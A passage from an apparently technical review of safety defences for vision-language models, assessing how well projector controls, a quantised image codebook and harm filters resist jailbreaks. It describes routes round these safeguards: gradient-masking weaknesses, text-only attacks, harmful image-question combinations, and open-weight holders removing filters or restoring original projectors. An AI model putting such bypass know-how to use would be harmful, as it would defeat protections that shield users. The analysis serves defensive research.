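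The filter provides essentially all of this protection. In each category, Q-MLLM's defence success rate matches the share of images that the filter assigned to any harmful category, to within 0.1 percentage points. For example, the filter classed 34.7% of bloody scenes as neutral and the other 65.3% as harmful, and the defence success rate was also 65.3%. When the filter missed an image, the patch codebook and the language model almost never prevented an answer that counted as harmful.

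Quantisation may also contribute little to the filter's performance. SafeCLIP reached 66.8% with the encoder's original summary vector, so the vector already contained much of the information before the projector. Zhao and colleagues attribute the further gain of 9.1 points to the training that aligns the summary vector with captions. They did not test an ordinary classifier trained on the aligned vector, which might do as well as the 128 entries.

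These scores depend on a very broad definition of harm. The judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to count any reference to a visible knife, alcohol or smoking as a violation, so an accurate description of a chef at work could fail. LLaVA-1.5 scores 1.0% mainly because it describes what it is shown. The definition may also disadvantage the competing detectors. LlavaGuard, for example, caught only 8.2% of the alcohol pictures, perhaps because most of them are not harmful under its own policy.

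For the same reason, the false positive rate of 3.6% may understate the inconvenience to users. The rate covers only neutral images, so a refusal to discuss a photograph of a wine bottle counts as a success. Like any control at the projector, the filter also has no access to the user's question.

Wrongly refusing 3.6% of harmless images is a problem when harmful images are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 images are harmful by this definition. The filter would catch about 76 of them and wrongly refuse about 356 of the other 9,900, so more than 80% of its refusals would be mistakes. A service with many harmful uploads would have a lower share of mistaken refusals, and it could send flagged images to a slower check instead of refusing them.

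### The loss of fine detail

Choosing one of 16,000 entries conveys about 14 bits. With one choice for each of 576 patches, the language model receives at most about 8,000 bits per picture, or 1,000 bytes, while the raw pixels take up about 339,000 bytes. Much of the pixel data is redundant, so the comparison exaggerates the loss, but some detail is still lost. The table compares the 7B model with LLaVA-1.5 and with an "enhanced" version of Q-MLLM, fine-tuned on the newer LLaVA-NeXT data.

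| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Q-MLLM-7B | Q-MLLM-7B, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 61.2 | 66.2 | 69.9 |
| POPE, average | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.9 |
| MM-Vet, recognition | 33.1 | 27.2 | 35.3 |
| MM-Vet, reading text | 21.2 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| MM-Vet, spatial questions | 22.9 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| MM-Vet, knowledge | 16.9 | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| MM-Vet, overall | 29.2 | 27.9 | 29.8 |

Quantisation seems to have made the model worse at perceiving images. It did worse at recognising things, reading text, judging positions and, on POPE, telling whether an object is present. It did better on ScienceQA and on knowledge questions, but these depend more on the language model, so the five-point gain on ScienceQA is not good evidence that quantised images are as informative as ordinary ones.

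Zhao and colleagues argue that better data can make up for the loss, and the enhanced version matches or beats LLaVA-1.5 on most of these tests. However, LLaVA-1.5 did not get the extra data, so the comparison does not show how much quantisation still reduces performance. They report no safety results for the enhanced version, and they acknowledge that the codebook may give unrelated inputs the same tokens.

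### Does quantisation block gradient attacks?

The main claim for the patch codebook is that it blocks the gradients attackers use to design perturbed images. In the two-dimensional example, moving the point slightly from (0.9, 0.2) does not change the output. The exact gradient is therefore zero, and an attacker who relies on it cannot tell which way to move the point. Without the gradient, points that produce a different token, such as (0.4, 0.6), are harder to find, but they still exist.

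Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers whose developers claimed they could resist attackers with full access. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks using approximate gradients and related techniques defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

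One of the six, thermometer encoding, resembles Q-MLLM. It converts the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so small changes often have no effect. Its developers measured 50% accuracy under attack. A better attack with the same limit on pixel changes reduced this to 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training left 30% accuracy, less than adversarial training achieved alone.

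In principle, an attacker with full access can get past this obstacle by approximating gradients through the quantiser, as Q-MLLM's developers did during training. Without that approximation, the projector could not have learned from the caption loss.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients. The published results for Q-MLLM-7B can be set against them:

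| Warning sign | Q-MLLM-7B |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | Not tested |
| Attacks without access to the model beat those with access | FigStep and MM-SafetyBench succeed 3 to 4% of the time and ImgJP never does, but the tasks differ |
| Attacks with unlimited pixel changes still fail | ImgJP never succeeds |
| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | Not tested |
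| Larger pixel changes do not help | ImgJP never succeeds at any limit |

Two of the signs are clearly present. Raising the limit from 8/255 to unlimited increased ImgJP's success on LLaVA-1.5 from 41.5% to 73.8%, but its success on Q-MLLM stayed at zero. This suggests that the attack was not working properly against the quantiser. It does not prove that a better attack would succeed, because the signs come from work on classifiers. An attacker with no limits can always fool a classifier by submitting a different picture, but there may be no picture that makes a particular language model comply. Passing the checklist would not have ruled out masking either, because it misses some cases, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

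The team examined how the attack fails, using one harmful request and 2,000 optimisation steps. The attacker's loss fell steadily on LLaVA-1.5, but on Q-MLLM it fell for about 250 steps and then levelled off. Larger step sizes produced bigger jumps between entries, and smaller ones achieved almost nothing. The team concludes that quantisation blocks the gradient path. If the path were completely blocked, the loss should not have fallen at all, so some approximate gradient was probably getting through. That would make the test somewhat stronger than one with no gradient, but the paper does not describe the approximation or compare it with others.

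Zhao and colleagues vary the step size but describe no adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the quantiser. They also say that they cannot guarantee robustness to methods that search without gradients. The harm filter has been tested even less, since all of the harmful pictures in its tests were unaltered. It depends on one summary vector from an ordinary CLIP encoder, and the paper does not show whether a small perturbation could move a harmful picture into a neutral entry.

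Q-MLLM argues that jailbreaks are harder than attacks on classifiers, partly because the attacker has only 16,000 codebook entries to choose from. But with 576 patches, those entries allow more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Text attacks are also limited to a fixed vocabulary, and one of them, GCG, still succeeded almost every time against undefended LLaVA in Lu and colleagues' tests. Q-MLLM is harder to attack in one way, because the attacker chooses pixels and can't set the tokens directly.

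Quantisation may even help the attacker in one respect. In an ordinary model, an attacker who wants one image to produce exactly the same tokens as another has to match the projector's output exactly. With a codebook, the attacker only has to get each patch into the same cell as the corresponding patch of the other image.

### Evidence from other quantised models

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on Q-MLLM, but two studies of other models that quantise images suggest caution. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports that images optimised with approximate gradients jailbroke Meta's Chameleon model on 47.5% of harmful prompts. Another version of the attack never succeeded when the real quantiser was in place, so testing only that version could have made the quantiser look like a perfect defence.

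Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested a model that combines a quantising image encoder, UniTok, with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows its average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of questions about images. The second row gives results after the team adversarially trained the encoder with perturbations of up to 8/255, leaving the codebook and language model unchanged.

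| Encoder | Clean images | Pixel changes up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UniTok | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Adversarially trained UniTok | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |

Both versions quantise their images, so quantisation cannot explain the difference. The ordinary version lost most of its accuracy under changes much smaller than the usual limit of 8/255. The team also optimised images that made the ordinary version produce chosen harmful captions, such as a request to transfer money. In the examples they show, the trained version still described the picture correctly.

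They also counted how many tokens changed in models built on another quantising encoder, TiTok, which turns each image into 128 tokens. Even attacks that failed to fool the model changed about 125 of the 128 on average. Small perturbations can therefore change nearly every token, contrary to the idea that quantisation absorbs them. But the failed attacks also show that changing tokens is not enough to fool the model, presumably because neighbouring codebook entries often mean much the same thing.

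Neither model is a close match for Q-MLLM. UniTok uses several codebooks at once, which probably makes its cells finer and makes it easier for an attack to move the encoder's output out of them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also mostly measured wrong answers instead of jailbreaks. Still, their results suggest that adversarially training the encoder could improve Q-MLLM. After this training, TiTok's tokens stayed mostly the same under attack, because the encoder's output moved less and remained in the same cells. Q-MLLM's codebook quantizes the output of an ordinary CLIP encoder that has had no such training.

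## Which routes go round a projector defence?

An attacker can get round a projector defence without getting a tampered picture past it. They can send a harmful request as plain text, which never enters the projector, or combine a picture and a question that are harmless separately but harmful together. An attacker who has the model's weights can also remove the control. How serious each route is depends largely on what the language model would do without the defence.

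### Text attacks

The most direct figures come from Lu and colleagues, who tested ProEAT on text attacks from JailBreakV-28K. These attacks disguise a harmful request with logic puzzles, persuasion or ready-made templates. Researchers first developed them against text-only language models. The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Defence | Logic | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
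| None | 64% | 25% | 69% |
| Hardened encoder (Robust CLIP) | 68% | 28% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained projector | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Full ProEAT, with language model | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The hardened encoder made almost no difference to text attacks. The same was true of the study's other two models, Bunny-4B and mPLUG-Owl2, where no text figure moved by more than six points. The full system nearly eliminated text attacks, but it also trains the language model to refuse. (Another table in the paper gives 2% for templates, not 8%, on what appears to be the same system.) Lu and colleagues tested the projector-only version only on image attacks, so none of the improvement on text can be credited to the projector.

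Their ablation on Bunny-4B gives some indirect evidence. The image results appeared earlier, and these are the text results from the same training runs:

| Training of Bunny-4B | Logic | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23% | 7% | 46% |
| 20 image steps, 10 text steps | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| Without projector step | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 image steps, no text steps | 0% | 15% | 7% |
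| No image steps, 10 text steps | 40% | 23% | 45% |

Leaving out the projector step changed none of the three figures, so it seems to have contributed nothing to the protection against text.

The bottom two rows are harder to explain. A model trained against text attacks but not image noise was no safer on text than the undefended model, while one trained against image noise but not text attacks resisted most of the text attacks. If the protection came from training on attacked text, the results should be reversed. The model trained on image noise may be using the shortcut of refusing whenever a picture looks unnatural. Lu and colleagues describe the test cases as combinations of text and image, so the pictures could have set off some of the refusals. If so, part of the protection would disappear when an attacker sends text alone. This is an inference, but it would be easy to check by running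 the same prompts without images.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, training the projector cut FigStep's success rate from 36% to 4%. Hardening the encoder left the success rate of template attacks near 69%. If training the projector also left it there, an attacker who knew both methods would switch to templates, and the model would be little safer against that attacker.

Results from a different kind of defence suggest that text and images need separate protection. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) presents CARE, which corrects the model's text and image representations separately. On Qwen2.5-VL, switching off the text correction raised attack success on JailBreakV from 6.6% to 14.3%. Switching off the image correction raised the success of one perturbed-image attack from 4.6% to 46.1%. On LLaVA-OneVision, the same changes raised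 attack success from 7.0% to 15.3% and from 14.8% to 45.7%, respectively. In these tests, the image correction provided most of the protection against perturbed images, but it could not fully replace the text correction.

### Is the text route the projector's fault?

A defender can reply that the text route existed before anyone added image input. If the language model stayed frozen, as in Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 system, a text attack that succeeds 10% of the time on the original model should succeed just as often on the version with vision.

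This is a reasonable argument in favour of the projector, though it doesn't settle whether 10% is acceptable. It also fails for LLaVA-style models, whose second training stage weakens refusals even on text alone (attack success on LLaMA-2 Chat rose from 10.4% to 54.4%). Adding a projector defence to such a model cannot lower that higher rate for text-only requests.

Ye and colleagues also list the loss of safety during fine-tuning among the main risks of vision-language models. They criticise the usual practice of freezing the vision encoder while updating the projector and language model, because it leaves the encoder without defences against harmful images. This may partly explain why image attacks work, but it cannot explain the loss of safety on text-only prompts, which bypass the encoder as well as the projector.

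If the second stage uses LoRA, the developer could easily restore the original text model exactly for requests without an image by switching off the added matrices. This follows from how LoRA works, but no experiment has tested it as a safety measure.

That guarantee would no longer apply if the attacker attached any image, even a blank one. The request would still be in the text, but the input would also contain image tokens, which do pass through the projector. A projector defence can reasonably be expected to ensure, at least, that adding an image does not make the model more compliant than it would be without one. ReGap, the projector method of Yang and colleagues, removed only about 15% of the difference in compliance.

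### One photograph, two questions

Some requests are harmful only because of how the image and the question combine. Suppose two people send the same photograph of cleaning products under a kitchen sink. One asks how to store them safely, and the other asks how to mix them to make fumes that will hurt someone. A filter that receives only the image has to treat both requests the same way. If it passes the photograph, it lets the harmful request through, and if it blocks the photograph, it also blocks the question about safe storage.

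More training data would not help, because what the filter lacks is the question. If a share p of the requests that come with a given image are harmful, then the filter's error rate on that image is at least

min(p, 1 − p)

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 questions about the cleaning products are harmful. Passing the photograph gives 10 errors and blocking it gives 990. A developer might care much more about harmful answers than about needless refusals. If a missed harmful request costs M and a needless refusal costs R, blocking is worthwhile only when

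p · M > (1 − p) · R, or p > R / (M + R)

Even if missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block an image only when more than 1 in 51 requests about it, or about 2%, are harmful. If 1% of the questions about the photograph are harmful, the best image-only filter lets it through and stops none of them. Image-only filters are therefore best suited to images that are nearly always a problem, such as pornography on a service for children.

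In this example, the language model may still refuse the second question because its wording reveals the harm. The harm is harder to detect if the user asks only whether two of the bottles would make a stronger cleaner together. Both the question and the picture seem harmless, but if the model says yes, the user could mix the two products and be poisoned.

### Can the projector leave the decision to the language model?

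A projector does not have to decide whether an image is acceptable, so the limit above need not apply to it. It can pass on image tokens from which the language model can recognise the cleaning products, and the language model can then assess them together with the question. Lee and colleagues' results on GLM-5.2 suggest that recognisable objects do reach the language model in this way. The system's safety then depends on how well the language model assesses such combinations, which many language models currently do badly.

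The 2025 benchmark SIUO pairs images and instructions that are each safe alone but unsafe together. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to only 13.2% of SIUO's cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 26.3%. Both models refused 0.2% of a separate set of harmless requests, so neither was cautious in general.

A larger test by a team at Apple had similar results. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 8,187 combinations of real images and text in 15 categories of harm. According to Promptfoo's *VLSU Plugin*, the documentation for a testing tool that uses the dataset, models often exceed 90% accuracy when judging the safety of an image or a text by itself, but drop to between 20% and 55% when they have to consider both. It also reports that in 34% of the errors, the model had classified both the image and the text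 correctly. The other errors involved a mistake about at least one of them, so combining the two is only part of the difficulty.

Such scores do not show where in the model the judgement goes wrong. A better projector might help if information about the hazard never reaches the language model; otherwise, the remedy has to be elsewhere.

### Hazards that get past the projector and are then lost

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSU-Bench, a benchmark designed to tell these apart, with 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region. In one pair, a traffic light changes from green to red while the user asks whether it is all right to cross. Every image and every request is harmless alone. The team asked each model whether the combination was safe, and separately whether it could see the relevant detail, such as the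 red light.

| Out of 60 image pairs | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail recognised in both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Both safety judgements correct | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard recognised | 19 | 30 | 12 |

InternVL3 got both safety judgements right for only about 15 pairs, the number expected from guessing. In total, the models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, and in 61 of those cases they had correctly identified the hazard when asked about it directly. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, also recognised the hazard in most of the unsafe images they judged safe (25 of 32 and 22 of 24).

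This is strong evidence that the projector had passed on the necessary information in those 61 cases. A connector that does not take the question as input produces the same image tokens for every question about an image. If the model can use those tokens to answer that the light is red, they must also contain that information when it wrongly answers that crossing is safe.

The team also traced where the information went by copying hidden states from the run with the safe image into the run with the unsafe one. A change in the answer indicated that the copied states carried the information. In early layers, it was in the image tokens, especially those for the edited region. In middle layers, it moved to the text after the image, and then to the last input token, which determines the answer.

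When the model misjudged a pair, the hazard shifted the hidden states for the edited image region as much as it did in correctly judged pairs. For the text after the image, the shift was only 9 to 20% as large as in correctly judged pairs when the question was about safety, but 75 to 85% as large when the question was what the image showed. Information about the hazard was therefore lost inside the language model, between the image tokens and the text that followed.

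A second set of 57 pairs, in which one word of the request changes, gave a similar result. The researchers replaced each picture with a written caption, so the information reached the language model without going through the projector. The three models judged 42, 38 and 24 pairs correctly with captions, compared with 43, 39 and 28 with pictures. Captions did not improve the results for these pairs, which suggests that making image tokens more like text would not have helped either.

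Changing how the language model processed the image did help. Greatly increasing the attention from the later text to the image tokens most likely to signal danger raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 of 180. It also recovered 32 of the 59 hazards that the models had recognised but missed, whereas amplifying all the image tokens or shifting the threshold for "unsafe" recovered at most 18. The adjustment also helped on MSSBench, an older benchmark whose images are not edited copies of each other. Correct pairs, out of 600, rose from 72 to 187 for InternVL3, from 107 to 137 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3.

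A projector might get a similar effect by producing image tokens that attract more attention when they show something dangerous. But the projector does not receive the question, so this would affect every question about a red light or a cleaning product. No experiment has tested this. The tests also used yes-or-no judgements and models newer than LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 has weaker vision, so it may lose more information about hazards before it reaches the language model.

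### The same image with a different task

A model may refuse a harmful question about a picture but comply when the user asks it to point to something in the picture. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 15,401 harmful items in both forms. Across models and kinds of harm, refusals were much less frequent when the task was to locate something in the image. In the LLaVA design, the two forms would produce identical image tokens, so no control that acts on the image alone could remove this difference. However, about 95% of the items concern social bias, so the study provides less evidence about physical dangers than its size suggests.

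Harm can also come from several pictures that are harmless individually. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, the researchers joined such pictures into a single image and gave it to moderation services and vision-language models. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) reports these results:

| System | Unsafe combinations caught | Safe combinations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's moderation service | 10% | 5% |
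| OpenAI's moderation service | 16% | 3% |
| Tencent's moderation service | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 10% |

The general models mostly did better than the moderation services, which supports having a language model make the decision. Even the best missed more than a quarter of the unsafe combinations. A projector like LLaVA's would be poorly suited to detecting these combinations, since it converts each patch separately and cannot relate one picture to another.

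High scores on tests of this sort should be interpreted with care. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *CSR-Bench* that a model can appear safe by using shortcuts in the text or the image, without understanding what the two mean together, so they pair their cases with text-only versions. This problem appears in SSU-Bench, where Qwen2.5-VL judged 23 of the 57 one-word pairs correctly without an image, so it must have got some of the answers from the wording alone.

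### Connectors that read the question

The argument about the two questions assumes that the projector receives only the image, which is true of LLaVA but not of every design. *IDEATOR* (2025) describes InstructBLIP's connector as also taking the instruction as input and extracting the features relevant to the task. Its output is closer to P(E(x), q) than to P(E(x)), so it could in principle produce different tokens for the storage and mixing questions.

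A safety control in a connector that reads the user's instruction would not be subject to the min(p, 1 − p) limit. However, it would have to do much of the language model's work, because it would need to interpret what the user wants. A small module may be worse at that than the language model, and the attacker would control both of its inputs, the image and the text. Nobody appears to have trained an instruction-reading connector to refuse, so it is unknown whether the gain would outweigh these drawbacks. The nearest example, the 2024 safety projector for LLaVA with a text-reading safety head, made the model safer but also too cautious.

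Another option is to put a guard around the whole model. In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu address requests in which a harmless text and a harmless image together express a harmful intention. They attribute the lack of progress largely to a shortage of examples, and built ImpForge, which generates them in 14 domains. A connector that takes the question as input would need similar training data.

### Who can change the weights?

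In the routes described so far, the attacker only sends inputs to the model. An attacker who can change the weights may be able to remove the control. Whether an attacker can do this depends on how the developer distributes the model.

| What the attacker can do | API user | Fine-tuning customer | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send text and images | yes | yes | yes |
| Change the language model | no | usually, through training data | yes |
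| Change the projector | no | only if the provider trains it | yes |
| Remove a separate filter | no | no | yes |

An API user sends requests to a model on the provider's servers and cannot alter the projector. The user can still try text attacks, harmful combinations and perturbed images, but has to optimise the images without gradients or prepare them on a similar model and hope that they transfer. A control at the projector is most useful in this setting because the user cannot remove it.

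When a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider trains a private version on the customer's examples and decides which parts to train. If the provider freezes the projector, fine-tuning cannot change it, but the language model can still learn to respond differently to the projector's image tokens. A projector that works by making the language model more likely to refuse could therefore lose its effect without changing. This is an inference from how the parts fit together, since the published tests of projector defences do not include later fine-tuning by a customer.

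A filter like the one in Q-MLLM should hold up better in this case because it blocks images before the language model runs, though this too is untested. If the provider keeps the encoder, projector and codebook frozen, training the language model cannot change which images the filter blocks. This is an advantage over refusals stored in the language model, but the filter covers only images that are harmful regardless of the question.

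A holder of open weights can do all of this and also edit the program, so they can bypass a filter without any training by removing the check. Replacing a retrained projector may be almost as easy. If the developer changed only the projector of a public model, as in Lu and colleagues' projector-only test, the original projector still fits the language model, and putting it back undoes the defence. If the language model has adapted to a new projector or codebook, the old projector would probably work badly and the holder would have to train a replacement. Lee and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter projector for GLM-5.2, so this is feasible even for very large models. The backdoor experiments show that training a projector can also make a model's answers more harmful.

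The language model's own safety training has much the same weakness. Research reviewed by Lee, Shu and Xiong shows that fine-tuning on a few examples, even harmless ones, can remove it, and that fine-tuning can also remove the safety of vision-language models. No current method of training a model to refuse gives much assurance against someone who can retrain it. It would therefore be unfair to reject projector controls on the grounds that someone with open weights can defeat them.

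Restoring the original projector gives the attacker the undefended vision-language model, with whatever refusals its language model still has. Removing the language model's refusals makes it more compliant with text as well as images. Someone who holds the weights and wants harmful answers would therefore usually gain more by fine-tuning the language model, and might never need to touch the projector. But swapping a module back takes less skill than fine-tuning, so a projector control could be the first safeguard to disappear from copies that people share online. No study has compared the effort needed to remove a projector control with the effort needed to remove the language model's refusals in the same model.

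## Does a projector defence carry over to another encoder or architecture?

Researchers designed the main projector defences around LLaVA-1.5, so a developer with a different model may have to repeat some or all of the work. The developer could try to reuse the trained projector, repeat the training recipe on their own model, or reuse only the direction in the language model's space that makes it refuse. Repeating the recipe has worked to some extent on other models. Reusing the projector or the direction is harder, because both depend on coordinates that differ from model to model.

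### Can a trained projector move to another model?

The first obstacle to reusing a projector defence with another model is vector size. In LLaVA-1.5's projector, the first weight table, W₁, accepts only vectors of CLIP's length (1,024), and the second, W₂, produces only vectors of Vicuna's length. Kimi K2.6's encoder produces 1,152 numbers per patch, so LLaVA's projector cannot process its output.

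Even if the sizes match, a projector may not work with a new encoder, because two encoders can express the same information in different coordinates. Suppose a new encoder E′ gives the old encoder's vectors rotated by R, so that E′(x) = R E(x). The old projector would then produce the wrong image tokens. Replacing W₁ with W₁R⁻¹ would restore the original tokens and any safety behaviour that depends on them. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so this kind of transfer depends on how closely a simple map can align their vectors.

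Lee and colleagues tried a simple map on the other side of the projector, in the work on GLM-5.2. They kept Kimi K2.6's encoder and its original projector but replaced the language model. The two language models shared 95,369 text tokens, each with a vector e in the old model and a vector e′ in the new one. The team fitted the affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that best predicts the new vectors from the old:

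g(e) = We + c

The projector's last step is also linear, so the map can be built into it without adding parameters. If h(v) is the output of the projector's hidden layer, the new projector is

P_new(v) = (W W₂) h(v) + (W b₂ + c)

Fitting the map takes minutes on one chip, but the fit is poor. For maps from Kimi to the Qwen3 models, the relative error on held-out tokens (squared error divided by the squared length of the true vectors) was 0.77 to 0.89, where predicting zero for every token would score 1. The cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors was 0.36 to 0.50, so they were typically 60 to 70 degrees apart.

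The team used the result only as a starting point for training. Even from there, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 650 of its 2,048 training steps before the loss fell sharply. They do not report a comparison with a random start, so it is unclear how much the map helped. They also fitted the map on words and then applied it to image tokens, which in GLM-5.2 lie almost at right angles to the words.

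A simple map can carry some visual content, however. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of connecting a frozen encoder, DINOv2, to a frozen Vicuna. One was a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles. It scored 0.35 on captions (by CIDEr), compared with 0.29 for a trained linear layer and 0.47 for a two-layer projector like LLaVA's. It also answered 25% of a set of questions about images correctly, compared with 21% for the linear layer and 34% for the two-layer projector. The two models' spaces evidently share some coarse structure, but none of these tests involved safety, and a defence may depend on finer detail than a rotation can match.

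### Has anyone moved a safety-trained projector?

ReGap, ProEAT and Q-MLLM repeated the training for their tests on other architectures, and none reports moving a finished safety-trained projector to an unrelated encoder. Lee and colleagues moved a projector between language models, but the projector had no safety training and the encoder stayed the same.

The closest case is the combination of ReGap with a hardened encoder. Yang and colleagues class SimCLIP and Robust CLIP as defences applied when the model runs, which suggests that they put these encoders into the finished model without retraining the projector. If so, the projector's safety benefit survived the change:

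| Encoder | Average unsafe rate, ordinary projector | With ReGap projector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.4% | 44.8% | 5.6 points |
| SimCLIP | 44.2% | 33.5% | 10.7 points |
| Robust CLIP | 43.9% | 33.6% | 10.3 points |

ReGap helped almost twice as much with the hardened encoders as with the original. But both hardened encoders keep their features close to CLIP's, so this is an easy test of transfer. Yang and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for ReGap combined with these encoders. A model with SimCLIP is much worse at reading text in images, so some of the extra safety could come from the model misreading images.

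If an encoder's features don't resemble CLIP's, a developer could fit a map from its features to CLIP's and build it into W₁. Malik and colleagues fitted linear maps of this kind, and with them, hardened encoders trained on images and text classified pictures much better than those trained only on ImageNet. A projector might therefore move more easily between encoders that both learned from captions. But Malik and colleagues did not attach a finished projector to the mapped features, and classifying a whole picture needs less detail than LLaVA's 576 patch vectors provide.

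### Can a refusal direction transfer?

The backdoor experiments on LLaVA suggested that training a projector can shift image tokens mainly along one direction. If safety training works similarly, a developer might be able to reuse that direction with a new encoder, because it lies in the language model's input space, which stays the same when only the encoder changes. The developer could train a new projector for the new encoder and encourage it to move harmful images along the old direction. This possibility follows from the design, but none of the three defences was built that way.

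Changing the language model is harder because the direction has to move to a new space. Under the affine map above, a direction d becomes Wd, since the constant c cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. The map predicted individual words poorly, so Wd could point far from any direction that triggers refusals in the new model. But Lee and colleagues measured the error only for words, and a refusal direction might transfer better or worse.

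Using the same method to find a new direction in another model may not work either. The "cat" and "dog" directions that could change GLM-5.2's answers had almost no counterpart in the Qwen3 models, even though those models answered correctly about the same pictures.

Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 method, InferAligner, that already borrows a safety direction from one language model to steer another. The direction is the difference between a safety-trained model's internal activations on safe and harmful prompts. They warn that steering methods often depend on the dataset used to find the direction and fail on other kinds of harmful input. A borrowed direction would therefore need testing on the new model as thoroughly as a new defence.

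### ReGap on other models

Retraining the defence on each model avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, because training finds new weights for that model. Yang and colleagues applied ReGap, which pulls image tokens towards word vectors, to two other models in this way. The average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4.

MiniGPT-4 tests the defence on a new architecture, but ShareGPT4V does not, because it shares LLaVA-1.5's design. MiniGPT-4's encoder comes from EVA-CLIP, and its connector is a Q-Former, a small network in which a fixed number of learned vectors collect information from the whole image.

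MiniGPT-4's figure covers only the HADES tests, because the model could not follow the instructions in the other two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had only part of its training data. The fairest comparison is therefore on HADES alone:

| Model | Unsafe rate on HADES | With ReGap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.2% | 54.4% | 10.8 points |
| ShareGPT4V | 47.0% | 33.4% | 13.6 points |
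| MiniGPT-4 | 54.4% | 30.1% | 24.3 points |

Much of MiniGPT-4's larger reduction comes from one test, with perturbed images, where the unsafe rate fell from 59.5% to 14.8%. Without that test, the reduction was 14 points, compared with 11 for LLaVA. The team checked that the answers were reasonable by reading them, but reported no accuracy scores for MiniGPT-4 or ShareGPT4V after ReGap. MiniGPT-4 already struggled with instructions, so it is unclear whether it became safer or just less capable.

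The ShareGPT4V results also complicate the explanation of why ReGap failed against typographic attacks on LLaVA. FigStep's unsafe rate barely changed on LLaVA but fell from 46.9% to 35.1% on ShareGPT4V. ShareGPT4V's more detailed captions may explain the difference. However, Yang and colleagues used only a quarter of its data, and one training run per model is not enough to tell.

### ProEAT on other models

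Lu and colleagues applied the full version of ProEAT, their adversarial training method, to Bunny-4B and mPLUG-Owl2. Bunny-4B has a SigLIP encoder and a small language model, Phi-3-mini. mPLUG-Owl2 is based on LLaMA-2-7B, and its developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model. The table gives average attack success over three text attacks and two image attacks, and accuracy on LLaVA-Bench.

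| Model | Attack success, undefended | With ProEAT | Accuracy, undefended | With ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2% | 5.4% | 54.5% | 57.7% |
| Bunny-4B | 26.6% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 43.4% | 6.8% | 65.0% | 61.5% |

The full method works on more than one combination of encoder and language model, at least against these attacks. But Lu and colleagues tested the projector-only version on LLaVA alone, and leaving out the projector step on Bunny made little difference. Most of the benefit on these models could therefore come from teaching the language model to refuse.

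Lu and colleagues credit mPLUG-Owl2's low attack success rates partly to its encoder, which they say became more robust because it was trained with the rest of the model. Their figures give little support for this. Without a defence, FigStep succeeded 32% of the time on mPLUG-Owl2 and 36% on LLaVA, while query-relevant images succeeded 31% of the time on mPLUG-Owl2 and 32% on LLaVA. With ProEAT, FigStep's rates were 14% on mPLUG-Owl2 and 18% on LLaVA, and the rates for query-relevant images were 3% and 0%.

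The choice of encoder could matter more for attacks that use optimised pixel noise, which these tests do not include. ProEAT's training behind SigLIP might fail against a strong attack, as Malik and colleagues' adversarial training did behind ordinary CLIP. ProEAT's success on FigStep does not rule this out.

### Q-MLLM on other models

Q-MLLM combines a fixed vocabulary of image tokens with a harm filter. Zhao and colleagues changed its language model and its encoder in separate versions. The 8B version keeps the CLIP encoder but replaces the language model with Llama-3-8B. A third version is based on InstructBLIP, which has a different encoder and a Q-Former.

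| Version | Jailbreaks, defence success | Harmful images, defence success | Neutral images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, undefended | 51.9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 98.4% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
| Q-MLLM-8B | 96.9% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
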